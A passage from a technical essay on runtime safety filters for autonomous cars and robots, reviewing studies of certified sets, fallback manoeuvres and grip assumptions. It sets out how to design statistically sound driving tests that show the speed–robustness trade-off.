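A fallback that can swerve as well as brake illustrates the drawbacks a larger set can have. At 20 m/s and μ = 1.05, full braking needs 19.4 m. Ignoring the time needed to turn the wheels and straighten out afterwards, moving 2 m sideways at the tyres' limit takes 0.62 s, and the car travels 12.5 m in that time. If the next lane is free, adding the swerve lets the filter wait another 6.9 m before it intervenes. This calculation is correct for the assumed grip.

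If the grip falls to 0.6, a car that starts to swerve 12.5 m before the obstacle moves only 1.1 m sideways by the time it gets there, and hits the obstacle at nearly full speed. With the braking fallback, the car would also have crashed, but at 13.1 m/s, so the better fallback makes this accident worse.

The engineer could instead add the swerve and still intervene at 19.4 m. The car would be no faster than before, but it could now avoid the obstacle at any grip down to about 0.43. A better fallback can therefore increase either speed or robustness. Using all of the improvement for speed has no downside as long as the model is right, but it adds no safety margin for when the model is wrong.

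In simulations by Miller and colleagues, using the unverified controller more did not always reduce the safety margin. They trained a network to decide when to switch controllers, rewarding it for using the unverified one and penalising it heavily for violating safety. In one vehicle-following scenario, the unverified controller's share of the time rose from 36% with a reachability-based filter to 53% with the network, and the shortest time to collision fell from 153 to 86 milliseconds. In a scenario with aircraft among buildings, the share rose from 65% to 89%, but the shortest time to collision increased from 506 to 639 milliseconds, evidently because the earlier filter had been switching at unhelpful moments.

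But the learned rule has weaker support than a computed set. The proof covers the best possible switching rule under that reward, which training may not find. In two of the five scenarios, the network used the unverified controller less than the reachability-based filter did. The network had no safety violations in 100 random trials of each scenario, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

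The reachability-based filter also produced an unexplained result. In the cruise-control scenario, it violated the safety distance from one of three starting conditions, even though this was the scenario in which Miller and colleagues could calculate the certified set exactly and used it for switching. The car may have started outside the set, where the guarantee does not apply.

### Two fallbacks on a real robot

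Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarged a certified set in both of the ways described above and tested it on hardware. Their vehicle, a small wheeled parcel-delivery robot, must stay within 1 m of a planned path.

One safety filter uses separate certified sets, computed in advance for different ranges of path curvature. While driving, it uses only the sets that match the path ahead, which gives a larger area than a single set that must be valid for every bend. The robot also has two fallback controllers, a slower one with a larger certified set and a faster one meant to recover sooner. The filter accepts an action if either fallback could recover from the state that action leads to.

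In simulations that used the same equations as the certified sets, the larger set had almost no drawback. Jäger and colleagues reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per design. With both fallbacks available, the filter let the robot drift up to 0.71 m from the path before intervening, compared with 0.60 m and 0.66 m for the single fallbacks. The largest deviation was 0.97 m, which was within the limit and about the same as with one fallback. The filter only had to predict one 0.05 s step ahead.

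The real robot needed far more warning. Its wheels slip and its motors take time to respond, and the equations included neither. This table gives the largest distance from the path in the hardware trials, over three circular tracks with injected faults:

| Prediction horizon | Slower fallback | Faster fallback | Both fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.4 m | 9.5 m | 10.8 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
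| 0.50 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

In this design, a longer horizon makes the filter stricter, because the filter predicts where the robot would be if the proposed action continued for that long. In gatekeeper, a longer search horizon makes the filter more permissive. An assessor therefore needs to know what a filter simulates over its horizon to tell whether a longer one makes it stricter or more permissive.

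With a 0.5 s horizon, the two-fallback design exceeded the 1 m limit in 3 of 43 interventions, while the two single-fallback designs stayed within it in all 86 of theirs. These are small numbers from one robot, but the violations happened when the filter switched straight to the faster fallback during a recovery, a switch that the second fallback had made possible. Only the 0.75 s horizon kept every design within the limit. Jäger and colleagues had gained room by enlarging the certified set, but on the real robot they had to give up some of it as margin.

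They then let a neural network drive an urban test track, with both fallbacks and a horizon of 0.6 s. The robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path in three runs. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the network needed only about one intervention per run and they had not tested that horizon in the circular trials with deliberate faults. They suggest including slip and motor delay in the certified sets, so that engineers would no longer have to find the horizon by trial and error.

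The rule for returning control mattered less. The filter returned control once the robot was well inside the certified set, and Jäger and colleagues varied how far inside it had to be. In the simulator with wheel slip, this had no consistent effect on the deviation. They attribute this to the shape of their certified sets, which extend well beyond the region where control returns. A filter that returns control close to the edge of its certified set might not give the same result.

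The rule for switching from one fallback to the other had a small effect even in the ideal simulation. The filter normally waits to switch until the robot is heading back towards the path. Removing that condition shortened the average recovery by only 0.05 s, too little to justify increasing the largest deviation by 1 cm, to 0.98 m, when the limit is 1 m.

### A faster filter with a stricter requirement

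Sometimes the car loses speed because of the fallback's objective, and reducing the margin would not recover that speed. In *Winning a Won Game*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 simulated F1TENTH races with each of three filters. The same controller drove every time, and the car had to complete two laps while overtaking as many opponents as it could. An overtake counted once the car had held its lead for 5 seconds.

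| What the filter protects | Races without a collision | Overtakes per race | Time for two laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 98.2% | 1.00 | 111.4 s |
| Getting ahead without a collision | 56.8% | 3.59 | 116.4 s |
| Getting ahead, then staying ahead without a collision | 98.0% | 9.63 | 97.4 s |

The first filter's car got stuck behind slower opponents because staying behind was enough to avoid a collision. The second filter's requirement ended once the car got ahead, so it could steer the car into a position in front of the opponent that was impossible to hold safely. This is similar to the middle state in the counterexample by Miller and colleagues, from which failure is unavoidable.

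With the third filter, the car overtook almost ten times as often as with the first, with no significant loss of safety, even though the third filter is in theory stricter. Its certified set lies inside the first filter's, because every state from which the car can get ahead and stay ahead without crashing is also a state from which it can avoid crashing. The car went faster because the third filter's corrections helped it to pass. Relaxing γ in the first filter might have brought the car closer to its opponent without giving it a way to pass.

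About 2% of the races with the third filter still included a collision, even though the simulator had no disturbances. The filters rely on learned estimates of safety, and Oh and colleagues note that guarantees for exact values do not automatically hold for learned ones. The random seeds varied where the opponents appeared, but the paper reports no race with altered grip, delayed controls or any other departure from the modelled conditions. The researchers did test disturbances on a four-legged robot jumping a gap, pushing it with simulated forces of up to 30 newtons. The paper also does not report how close the cars came to each other while passing. The 98.0% rate of collision-free races therefore applies to the track and tyres the filter was built for, and a car that overtakes nine or ten times per race may have much less safety margin when the grip drops.

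## Designing a driving test that can show the trade-off

A more permissive safety filter usually makes the car faster on roads that match the filter designers' assumptions and less safe on roads that don't. A driving test can show both effects only if it includes both kinds of road, with enough runs to tell a real difference from chance.

### Varying the filter and the road separately

The engineer varies the filter's conservativeness, for instance with four decay rates γ from 0.08 to 0.55. The engineer also varies how far the road departs from the verified envelope, for instance with five grip levels from the assumed 1.05 down to 0.45, and tests all 20 combinations. If the strict filter were tested only on wet roads and the permissive one only on dry roads, a difference in crashes could come from the filter or from the road.

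The filter has to keep its original assumption about the road's grip while the actual grip changes, as it did in Borquez and Fisac's simulation. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) used a filter that takes the grip as an input, so they could set the actual grip and the filter's assumed grip independently.

A test that stays inside the verified envelope cannot reveal lost robustness, however many laps it includes. The proof covers every setting there, so the crash rate should be zero at both γ = 0.08 and γ = 0.55. That leaves only performance to compare, and the permissive filter will usually perform better. These tests are still worth running, because a crash would mean the software has a fault, the list of assumptions is incomplete, or the filter never had a valid proof.

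The grip levels should go low enough that even the strictest filter starts to fail. Otherwise the test shows only that this filter's limit is below the lowest grip tried. The filters also make assumptions about brake delay and errors in the obstacle's measured position, so the test should vary these too, first one at a time and then in realistic combinations, such as low grip and poor sensing in rain.

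Low grip can make the learned controller worse, as well as affecting the filter. Borquez and Fisac did not test low grip on familiar tracks, so the crashes in their tests could be due to the unfamiliar track, the violated grip assumption, or both. To separate these causes, an engineer needs low-grip runs with a controller trained on similar corners and at similar grip.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
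|---|---|---|
| Crash or boundary-violation rate | Share of runs in which the car hits something or leaves the track | Depends on which part of the car has to cross the boundary |
| Completion rate | Share of runs that finish the route within the time limit | Combines crashed cars with slow or stuck ones |
| Timeout rate | Share of runs that reach the time limit without a crash | Depends on the limit chosen |
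| Lap time | Time from start to finish | Exists only for completed laps |
| Intervention rate | Share of time steps in which the filter changes the action | Depends on the controller, and counts a slight correction the same as an emergency stop |
| Share of actions allowed | Share of proposed actions that pass the filter's check | Depends on the controller |
| Smallest margin reached | Lowest value of h during a run | The filter's own h is wrong outside the envelope |
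| Largest departure tolerated | Lowest grip at which the failure rate stays below a stated limit | Means little without the limit and the number of runs |

The violation rate can depend heavily on how a boundary violation is defined. Sahin and colleagues count one when the car's centre of gravity crosses the edge of the track. By that definition, a car 1.8 m wide can have almost 0.9 m of its body outside the track without a violation. The definition is acceptable for comparing filters within one test, but violation rates from papers that use different definitions are not comparable.

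The engineer should record the smallest margin the filter computed and also recompute it with the true grip. In the earlier example of a car stopping on a wet road, the filter computed 5 m to spare when the car was really 10 m short.

The recomputed margin can distinguish two filters even when neither has crashed. If neither crashes in 300 runs, but one comes within 0.1 m of the true edge in its worst 5% of runs and the other stays 2 m away, the first is probably closer to failing. Comparing only each filter's lowest margin is less reliable, because a filter with more runs has more chances to produce a very low one.

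### Lap times when some laps fail

Without a filter, Borquez and Fisac's controller averaged 23.6 s per lap at full grip, while the filtered cars took 30 to 31 s. But the unfiltered car crashed in 45 of its 60 laps, and the average covers only the 15 it completed, so the average is a poor measure of how quickly the controller gets round the track.

Counting the failed attempts reverses the ranking. The unfiltered car crashed three times for every lap it completed. If each failed attempt lasted 12 s (an assumed figure), the car would need 3 × 12 + 23.6 s, or about 60 s, per completed lap. The filtered cars completed every lap at that grip, so their averages stay the same.

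Oh and colleagues built a similar penalty into their simulated races. After a collision, the car stayed in place for 3 s and then restarted from the nearest point on the centreline. Every race therefore had a finishing time, and collisions made it longer. The 3 s delay is arbitrary, though, and greatly understates the harm of a real crash, so the number of crashes still has to be reported separately.

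Another option is to compare lap times only on starts from which both filters finish. This prevents one filter from looking faster because it failed on the slow tracks, but it leaves out the hardest starts. The engineer should report how many pairs of runs remain.

### Interventions and allowed actions

The intervention rate is easy to log but can mislead, because the same filter can seem very conservative with one controller and hardly noticeable with another. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested filters (which they call shields) on several simulated tasks, including drone delivery on a grid. In the larger of two delivery tasks, the same strict filter allowed 16% of actions from a controller trained only to do the task, 98.7% from one trained to be cautious, and 76.2% from one that acted at random.

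The share of allowed actions does not even rank the controllers by how dangerous they are. In the smaller delivery task, the filter allowed 55.4% of the cautious controller's actions and 72.2% of the random controller's. Without a filter, the cautious controller had a 1.4% chance of failing and the random one 96.2%. The filter blocked any action with even a tiny risk, and the cautious controller evidently proposed many such actions.

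Outside the verified envelope, a low intervention rate can be a bad sign. When Sahin and colleagues made their filter assume more grip than the road had, it intervened less often and the car left the track more often. The rate also differed by 23 percentage points between two consecutive drives at the same setting in a real car with a human driver.

*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) reports the ratio of necessary interventions to all interventions, which is more informative than the number of interventions alone. In a driving simulator, an engineer can test whether an intervention was necessary by returning to the moment before it and letting the controller continue with the filter off. If the car then fails, the intervention was necessary. The replay has to use the road's true grip, because braking that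 is unnecessary on a dry road may be essential on a wet one.

An engineer can measure permissiveness independently of the controller by testing every filter on the same states and commands. For example, they could save 10,000 states from earlier drives, pair each with the same grid of steering and braking commands, and count how many commands each filter would allow. This requires no further driving. It does not show how often a filter would override a particular car, so the ordinary intervention rate is still useful for predicting how a given controller will drive.

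### Completing the drive

A driving test should measure progress as well as safety, because a parked car never crashes. In a simulated navigation task over 100 random episodes, the filter in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* scored 100% on safety but reached the goal in only 71% of episodes. A competing method, which trained the controller and the safety function together, scored 98.49% on safety and reached the goal in 89%. The two measures rank the methods in opposite order, so a test that reported only one would hide the trade-off.

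The test also needs a definition of a completed drive. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated highway trips with required checkpoints, forbidden areas and a limited budget for finishing. They introduced faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint. The car completed 44% of trips both without a filter and with a Simplex filter that checked only driving safety. It completed 73% with a monitor that also predicted whether the trip could still succeed.

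These incomplete trips came from bad route commands, which a different decay rate would not have corrected. Testers should therefore record the cause of each incomplete trip: a crash, a stationary car, a wrong route or slow progress. Only a stationary car or slow progress suggests that the filter may be too conservative, and even then the controller may be the cause.

### Controls and controllers

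Some runs should use no filter. If the unfiltered car rarely crashes, the test is too easy to show how much a filter helps. If the unfiltered car crashes less often than the filtered one, the filter is making driving less safe. The test should also include the most conservative and most permissive fixed filters, because a filter that adjusts its margin while driving is worthwhile only if it balances speed and safety better than a fixed filter does.

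The last control is a filter rebuilt for the true conditions. In simulations at a grip of 0.6, Sahin and colleagues' filter built for 0.92 let the car leave the track in all 30 runs, while one rebuilt for 0.6 kept it on the track every time. The wrong grip assumption therefore caused the failures. The rebuilt filter also shows how fast a filtered car can go on that road, so the engineer doesn't blame the filter when the tyres limit the speed.

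The choice of controller matters as much. A poor controller is useful because it keeps pushing the car towards the edge of the certified set, where the filter has to intervene. Sahin and colleagues deliberately mistuned theirs so that it left the track in every unfiltered run. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) used a poorly tuned racing controller that collided in roughly half of its unfiltered runs.

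The test needs both a controller that never finishes a lap without the filter and a competent one that usually finishes safely by itself. Measuring how much the filter slows the car requires an unfiltered lap time, which only the competent controller can provide. But if the test used only that controller, a low crash rate might be due to good driving rather than the filter.

All combinations should use the same tracks, starting positions and random disturbances. Oh and colleagues ran each of their filters on the same 1,000 random seeds, and Tsai and Hariri used the same traffic and fault schedules for every method. Pairing the runs this way prevents one filter from getting an easier set of tracks by chance.

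### How many runs are enough

Suppose a filter's true failure rate is p and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, known as the one-sided 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all without failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
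|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| about 30,000 | 0.01% |

For more than about 30 runs, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of runs. Sahin and colleagues ran 30 simulations in each combination, so a result of no violations is compatible with a failure rate of almost one in ten. Thirty runs are enough to distinguish a filter that nearly always fails from one that rarely does, but not a 1% failure rate from a 5% one.

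One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. An engineer who wants to show a rate below 1% with 300 runs therefore cannot allow any failures. The engineer also has to fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the bound too low.

An exact McNemar test can compare two filters run from the same starts, using only the runs in which one fails and the other does not. Suppose the permissive filter fails in six runs that the strict one completes, and the strict filter never fails in a run that the permissive one completes. If the filters were equally safe, all six failures would fall on the same filter with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Oh and colleagues used this test to compare collision-free races.

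At least six such runs are needed for a difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Six extra failures are a difference of 20 percentage points with 30 runs per filter, but only 2 points with 300. A small test can therefore miss a large difference. Oh and colleagues ran 1,000 races per filter and found collision-free rates of 98.2% and 98.0%, each with a 95% interval of about one point either side. Their comparison therefore rules out a large loss of safety on the modelled track.

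These bounds apply only to runs that played no part in choosing the settings. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* chose the smallest margin at which the filter classified no unsafe test state as safe. This is a sensible way to choose a margin, but it guarantees zero errors of this kind on those test states, so an engineer would need a fresh set of states to estimate the error rate.

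### Why repeated laps may not be independent

A deterministic simulator produces the same lap every time it starts the same car from the same place. Small random changes to the start make the laps look different, but every lap still has the same corners. A filter that handles a hairpin on one lap will probably handle it on the next, and the laps don't show whether it could handle a sharper hairpin elsewhere.

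A standard approximation converts related runs into an equivalent number of independent ones:

equivalent runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

Here m is the number of runs on each track, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same track, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If 60 laps are divided equally among three tracks, they give as much information as about 21 independent laps when ρ = 0.1, and only three when ρ = 1. With ρ = 0.1, the upper bound on the failure rate when no lap fails is about 13%, compared with 4.9% for 60 independent laps.

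Borquez and Fisac ran each method for 60 laps in total across three tracks. If laps on the same track tend to turn out alike, the 4.9% bound is too optimistic for the filters that had no failures. The size of the error can't be estimated from these data, because without any failures there is no way to tell whether failures cluster on particular tracks. It is better to use many tracks with one run on each, which avoids the problem.

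The same caution applies to Tsai and Hariri's completion rates. They ran 108 trips per method, 12 for each of the nine combinations of three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts. The reported interval of ±9 points around the 44% completion rate treats all 108 trips as independent. If the correlation between trips in the same combination (ρ) were 0.2, the interval would be about ±17 points. The improvement to 73% would probably still be real, but its size would be much less certain.

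On a real car, laps in one session also share the same tyres, temperature and calibration. Ten laps in one afternoon therefore measure how repeatable the car is that afternoon, and the engineer has to test on other days to learn how it behaves then.

### A comparison over five laps

In *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing*, Hunter and Enyioha (2026) compared five controllers in a simulated F1TENTH car: one hand-written, three learned, and a filtered version of one of the learned controllers. Each drove five recorded laps of a track that the learned controllers had not trained on. They conclude that the filter reduced collisions without losing much speed.

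Their table gives average collisions, and every average is a multiple of 0.2, as expected if each is a total divided by five. Multiplying by five recovers the counts:

| Controller | Average collisions | Implied collisions in five laps | Average lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 0.4 | 2 | 40.3 s |
| Main learned controller | 0.4 | 2 | 40.4 s |
| Main learned controller with filter | 0.2 | 1 | 40.6 s |
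| Simpler version of the learned controller | 0.8 | 4 | 40.1 s |
| Ordinary neural network | 1.2 | 6 | 39.5 s |

The evidence for the filter is that the car with it had one collision and the car without it had two. That is the most even split possible for three collisions, so it is consistent with the two cars being equally safe. The largest difference in the table is six collisions against one. If collisions were independent and equally likely for both cars, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in eight. That comparison is also between different controllers, so it could not show the effect of the filter.

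The lap times have the same weakness. The filtered car was 0.2 s slower, but the table doesn't show how much the times varied from lap to lap. The filter may well reduce collisions, but if it does halve the rate from 0.4 to 0.2 per lap, a test would need about 120 independent laps with the filter and 120 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### A complete test plan

The following plan is for simulation, where crashes cost nothing. The filter assumes a grip of 1.05 throughout, except in the rebuilt control.

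| Part of the test | Choice |
|---|---|
| Filter settings | γ = 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.55 |
| True grip | 1.05, 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45 |
| Competent controller | Trained on varied tracks at all five grip levels |
| Poor controller | Trained only on gentle left-hand bends at a grip of 1.05 |
| Tracks | 300 new layouts, with one fixed start on each |
| One run | One lap, ending early if any wheel leaves the track, the car hits something or 90 s pass |
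| Controls | No filter at every grip level, and a filter with γ = 0.55 rebuilt for each of the four lower grip levels |

Each controller needs 6,000 runs across the four filter settings, 1,500 without a filter and 1,200 with the rebuilt filters. The two controllers together need 17,400 runs. At about 30 s per run, this is 145 hours of driving, which seven simulators running in real time would finish in under a day.

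A run fails if the car collides or puts a wheel off the track, and timeouts are reported separately. A setting passes a grip level if at most 1 of its 300 runs fails, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 1.6%, below the stated limit of 2%. The engineer works down from the highest grip level and counts passes only until the first level the setting does not pass. The last level counted is the largest departure in grip that the setting tolerates.

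This rule is strict. A filter with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass a given level 96% of the time, but one with a rate of 0.5% would pass only 56% of the time, even though it meets the 2% limit. More runs would reduce these wrongful rejections. The limit is far too high for a public road and only reflects what 300 runs can establish about conditions that the proof does not cover.

A summary can take lap times from the competent controller and failures from the poor one. The numbers in this model table are invented:

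| Filter | Lap time at grip 1.05 | Failures at 1.05 | At 0.90 | At 0.75 | At 0.60 | At 0.45 | Lowest grip passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 s | 171 | 188 | 214 | 251 | 287 | None |
| γ = 0.08 | 33.0 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 0.60 |
| γ = 0.16 | 32.4 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 41 | 0.75 |
| γ = 0.32 | 32.1 s | 0 | 0 | 4 | 22 | 77 | 0.90 |
| γ = 0.55 | 32.0 s | 0 | 1 | 11 | 38 | 112 | 0.90 |
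| γ = 0.55, rebuilt for the true grip | 32.0 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |

At a grip of 1.05 the rebuilt filter is the same as the original, so no extra runs are needed there. In this example, relaxing γ from 0.08 to 0.16 saves 0.6 s per lap and raises the lowest grip passed from 0.60 to 0.75. Relaxing it from 0.32 to 0.55 saves another 0.1 s and leaves the lowest grip passed unchanged, but failures at a grip of 0.75 rise from 4 to 11, which the last column does not show. If the permissive filter fails on the same four layouts and seven others, the chance of a difference this one-sided between equally safe filters is about 1.6%.

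## A racing simulation with fixed and confidence-adjusted filters

Borquez and Fisac ran a small version of such a test. They compared a strict filter, a permissive filter, and an adaptive filter that adjusts its decay rate γ while the car drives, at the grip the filters assume and at much lower grip. The adaptive filter completed every lap and had a faster average than the strict filter at both grip levels. Its performance on other tracks would depend on why it became strict in the right places.

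### The car, the tracks and the filter

The study simulates an F1TENTH car using the benchmark suite from *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (Evans, Trumpp and colleagues, 2024). The learned controller takes two scans from a laser range sensor and outputs a steering angle and a speed. Borquez and Fisac trained it with TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates the reward they will bring.

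The five training tracks had only left-hand corners of at most 85°, while the three test tracks included right turns and corners of up to 135°. This narrow training probably explains why the controller crashed so often without a filter. When Evans and colleagues trained agents on a scaled-down Monaco circuit with 16 corners, the best finished every test lap on all four of the study's tracks.

The filter uses a backup barrier function, which computes h by simulating a fallback manoeuvre. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) shows that with a good manoeuvre, the certified set can come close to the largest one possible.

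Borquez and Fisac's filter has three such manoeuvres: braking to a stop with the wheels straight, at full left lock, or at full right lock. The barrier h is the clearance the car would keep from the track boundary along the best of the three. If braking straight would leave 0.1 m, braking to the left 0.5 m, and braking to the right would hit the wall, then h is 0.5 m. The filter applies the usual barrier condition to that value.

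The filter predicts the car's motion with the simulator's own equations and a grip of μ = 1.05, so its model is exact at that grip. This value matches the default of 1.0489 in F1TENTH Gym's *Customized Usage Example*, which comes from measurements on a concrete floor. Borquez and Fisac reduced the simulator's grip to 0.6 for the low-grip laps and left the filter unchanged.

### What the permissive setting gained and lost

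Each method drove 60 laps at each grip level. Lap times are averages over completed laps.

| Filter | Grip | Completed | Timeouts | Crashes | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 15 | 0 | 45 | 23.6 s |
| Fixed, γ = 0.08 | 1.05 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 31.4 s |
| Fixed, γ = 0.55 | 1.05 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 30.4 s |
| Adjusted by confidence | 1.05 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 30.2 s |
| None | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 60 | No completed laps |
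| Fixed, γ = 0.08 | 0.6 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Fixed, γ = 0.55 | 0.6 | 48 | 2 | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted by confidence | 0.6 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 30.8 s |

Relaxing γ from 0.08 to 0.55 cut lap time by 1.0 s, or 3.2%, at full grip. At low grip, the relaxed filter crashed on ten of its laps, or 17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9–28% if the laps were independent.

The permissive filter saves time on one surface and crashes on another, so its value depends on how often the track is slippery. If one lap in a hundred is slippery, the filter crashes about once in 600 laps and saves about ten minutes over those laps. If one lap in ten is slippery, it crashes about once in 60 laps and saves 54 seconds. An engineer can judge whether the time saved is worth one crash.

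On the slippery track, the permissive filter had no speed advantage. Its completed laps averaged 31.9 s, compared with 31.3 s for the strict filter, and two more laps ran out of time. Late, hard corrections may have slowed the car. But the averages cover different sets of laps, and the paper gives no results for individual tracks, so the difference could come partly from a different mix of tracks.

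The strict filter's lap time hardly changed when the grip fell. By contrast, one conventional planner in Evans and colleagues' tests calculated its speed from the friction coefficient, and its lap time on the Austrian track rose from about 17 s to 22 s as the coefficient fell from 1.0 to 0.5. The strict filter could not adjust its speed in this way, but it was already slow enough for the slippery surface.

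The decay rate also explains only a small part of the time lost to filtering. At full grip, the permissive filter was still 6.8 s slower than the unfiltered controller, whereas varying γ across its whole range changed the time by 1.0 s. The 6.8 s figure is rough because the unfiltered car completed so few laps, but the comparison suggests that the choice of fallback manoeuvres matters more. At every γ, the car must be able to brake to a stop without touching the boundary, although a good driver could often steer through the corner at a higher speed. Adding a fallback manoeuvre that follows the track might therefore save more time than raising γ.

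### From a laser scan to a decay rate

The adjusted filter repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them, processes what the controller observes. Borquez and Fisac trained it on the controller's own observations, so it should rebuild familiar scans accurately and unfamiliar ones badly.
2. The monitor measures the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. This is the reconstruction error.
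3. The monitor converts the error into a confidence score from 0 to 1, with a small error giving a high score.
4. A schedule converts the score into γ, from 0.08 at zero confidence to 0.55 at full confidence, and the filter applies the barrier condition with that value.

On straights and gentle corners, which resembled the training tracks, γ stayed high. At sharp corners, the confidence fell and so did γ. Borquez and Fisac show one sharp corner on the slippery track where the car crashed with the permissive filter but got through with either the strict or the adjusted filter.

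Inside the verified envelope, a misleading score can only make the car slower than necessary; it cannot cause a crash. The proof holds even if γ changes at every step, because the barrier condition keeps h from becoming negative for any γ the schedule selects. Outside the envelope, the proof does not apply, and the score affects safety as well as speed.

The adjusted filter was 0.2 s faster than the permissive one at full grip and 0.5 s faster than the strict one at low grip. The paper gives these lap times with a ± of about 0.2 s but doesn't define it. If this is the standard deviation of single laps, both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, assuming independent laps. If it is the standard error of each average, the 0.2 s difference is indistinguishable from noise and the 0.5 s difference could also be due to chance. The 1.0 s difference between the two fixed filters is clear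 in either case.

The drop from ten crashes with the permissive filter to none with the confidence-adjusted one is harder to attribute to chance, but it doesn't show that the confidence score was necessary. Borquez and Fisac tested no fixed γ between the two extremes, and with a setting such as 0.2 the car might also have completed every lap at a similar speed. A simple rule that made the filter strict whenever the scan showed a sharp corner might have worked too, without an autoencoder.

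One check would be to record the values of γ from a lap and replay them in random order. The filter would then be strict equally often but in the wrong places. If it still completed every lap, the timing of the confidence score would have contributed little.

### The two conditions

Borquez and Fisac predict that, under two conditions, the adjusted filter will be as fast as its most permissive setting inside the verified envelope and as safe as its strictest setting outside it. The controller must be more likely to act unsafely where its confidence is low. Outside the envelope, confidence must also be low wherever the filter's model is wrong.

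The evidence that low confidence goes with unsafe actions is indirect. Confidence fell at sharp corners, which the controller had not trained on, and the controller crashed in most laps without a filter, but the paper does not report the confidence score just before those crashes. A direct test would compare the score in the last second before each of the 105 unfiltered crashes at the two grip levels with the score on stretches the car drove safely.

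Such a test is worthwhile because an autoencoder can also miss unfamiliar inputs. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) note in *OOD-RL-Bench* that it sometimes reconstructs them too well, and that its reconstruction error is not a calibrated probability. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that the controller will act safely nine times out of ten.

The other condition is that confidence is low wherever the filter's model is wrong. This can happen because the model is wrong in places that are also unfamiliar to the controller, or because the model's errors push the car into unfamiliar states. The first happened in the experiment. Borquez and Fisac state that the autoencoder cannot observe friction. It reacted to the unfamiliar shape of the sharp corners, where low grip also made the filter's predictions wrong.

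This overlap comes partly from the choice of tracks, because a corner sharper than any in training is both new to the controller and demanding for the tyres. The overlap may also be greater in the simulator than it would be for a real car.

### What low grip changes in the simulator

In the equations that Evans and colleagues give for the simulator, μ affects only how the car rotates and slides sideways. The car's speed changes at exactly the commanded rate, regardless of grip. A separate parameter limits acceleration to 9.51 m/s² by default in F1TENTH Gym. If Borquez and Fisac used these equations and the limit also applies to braking, their car could still brake at 9.51 m/s² on the slippery track. Real tyres at μ = 0.6 allow only 5.9 m/s². From 5 m/s, the simulated car would stop in 1.3 m and a real one in 2.1 m.

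Unlike a real car on a slippery road, the simulated car could brake as hard as a filter that intervenes late commands. The permissive filter's crashes therefore probably happened because the car turned later or wider than the filter predicted. A strict filter also leaves more room for this error, which is consistent with its better record.

It also means that the filter still predicted braking on straights correctly at low grip. Its predictions could fail only when the car was turning, and confidence fell in the sharpest turns. On a real slippery surface, stopping distances grow on straights as well. The scans look familiar there, so the adjusted filter would be permissive even though its predicted stopping distances were too short.

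The simulated loss of cornering grip was mild as well. In these equations, the sideways force grows without limit as the tyres slip. Gym-Khana's *Dynamic Models*, the documentation of a related simulator, notes that the basic single-track model has no explicit tyre-force model and recommends a more detailed vehicle model for realistic tyre saturation.

The difference is large at racing speeds. With the default parameters, a car at 5 m/s with its wheels at full lock settles into a circle of radius 0.95 m at μ = 1.05 and 1.08 m at μ = 0.6, and takes about 75% longer to settle at the lower grip. Real tyres at μ = 0.6 could not hold a circle tighter than about 4.2 m at that speed. The 60 clean laps of the strict and adjusted filters are therefore weaker evidence about slippery roads than μ = 0.6 suggests. These calculations use the standard equations and parameters, and Borquez and Fisac don't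 report whether they changed them.

### A familiar track that has become slippery

If someone wet the floor of one of the training tracks, the laser scans would look as they did in training, because the walls wouldn't have moved. Confidence should stay high and γ should stay near 0.55, so the adjusted filter would be almost as permissive as the fixed filter that crashed. This is an inference, because Borquez and Fisac did not test low grip on familiar tracks.

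There might be little warning, as an example with realistic tyres shows. The controller has learned to take a gentle left-hand corner of radius 3 m at 5 m/s, which requires a sideways acceleration of 8.3 m/s². Tyres with a grip of 1.05 can supply up to 10.3 m/s². At a grip of 0.6 they can supply only 5.9 m/s², so the car drifts outwards, following a circle of about 4.2 m radius.

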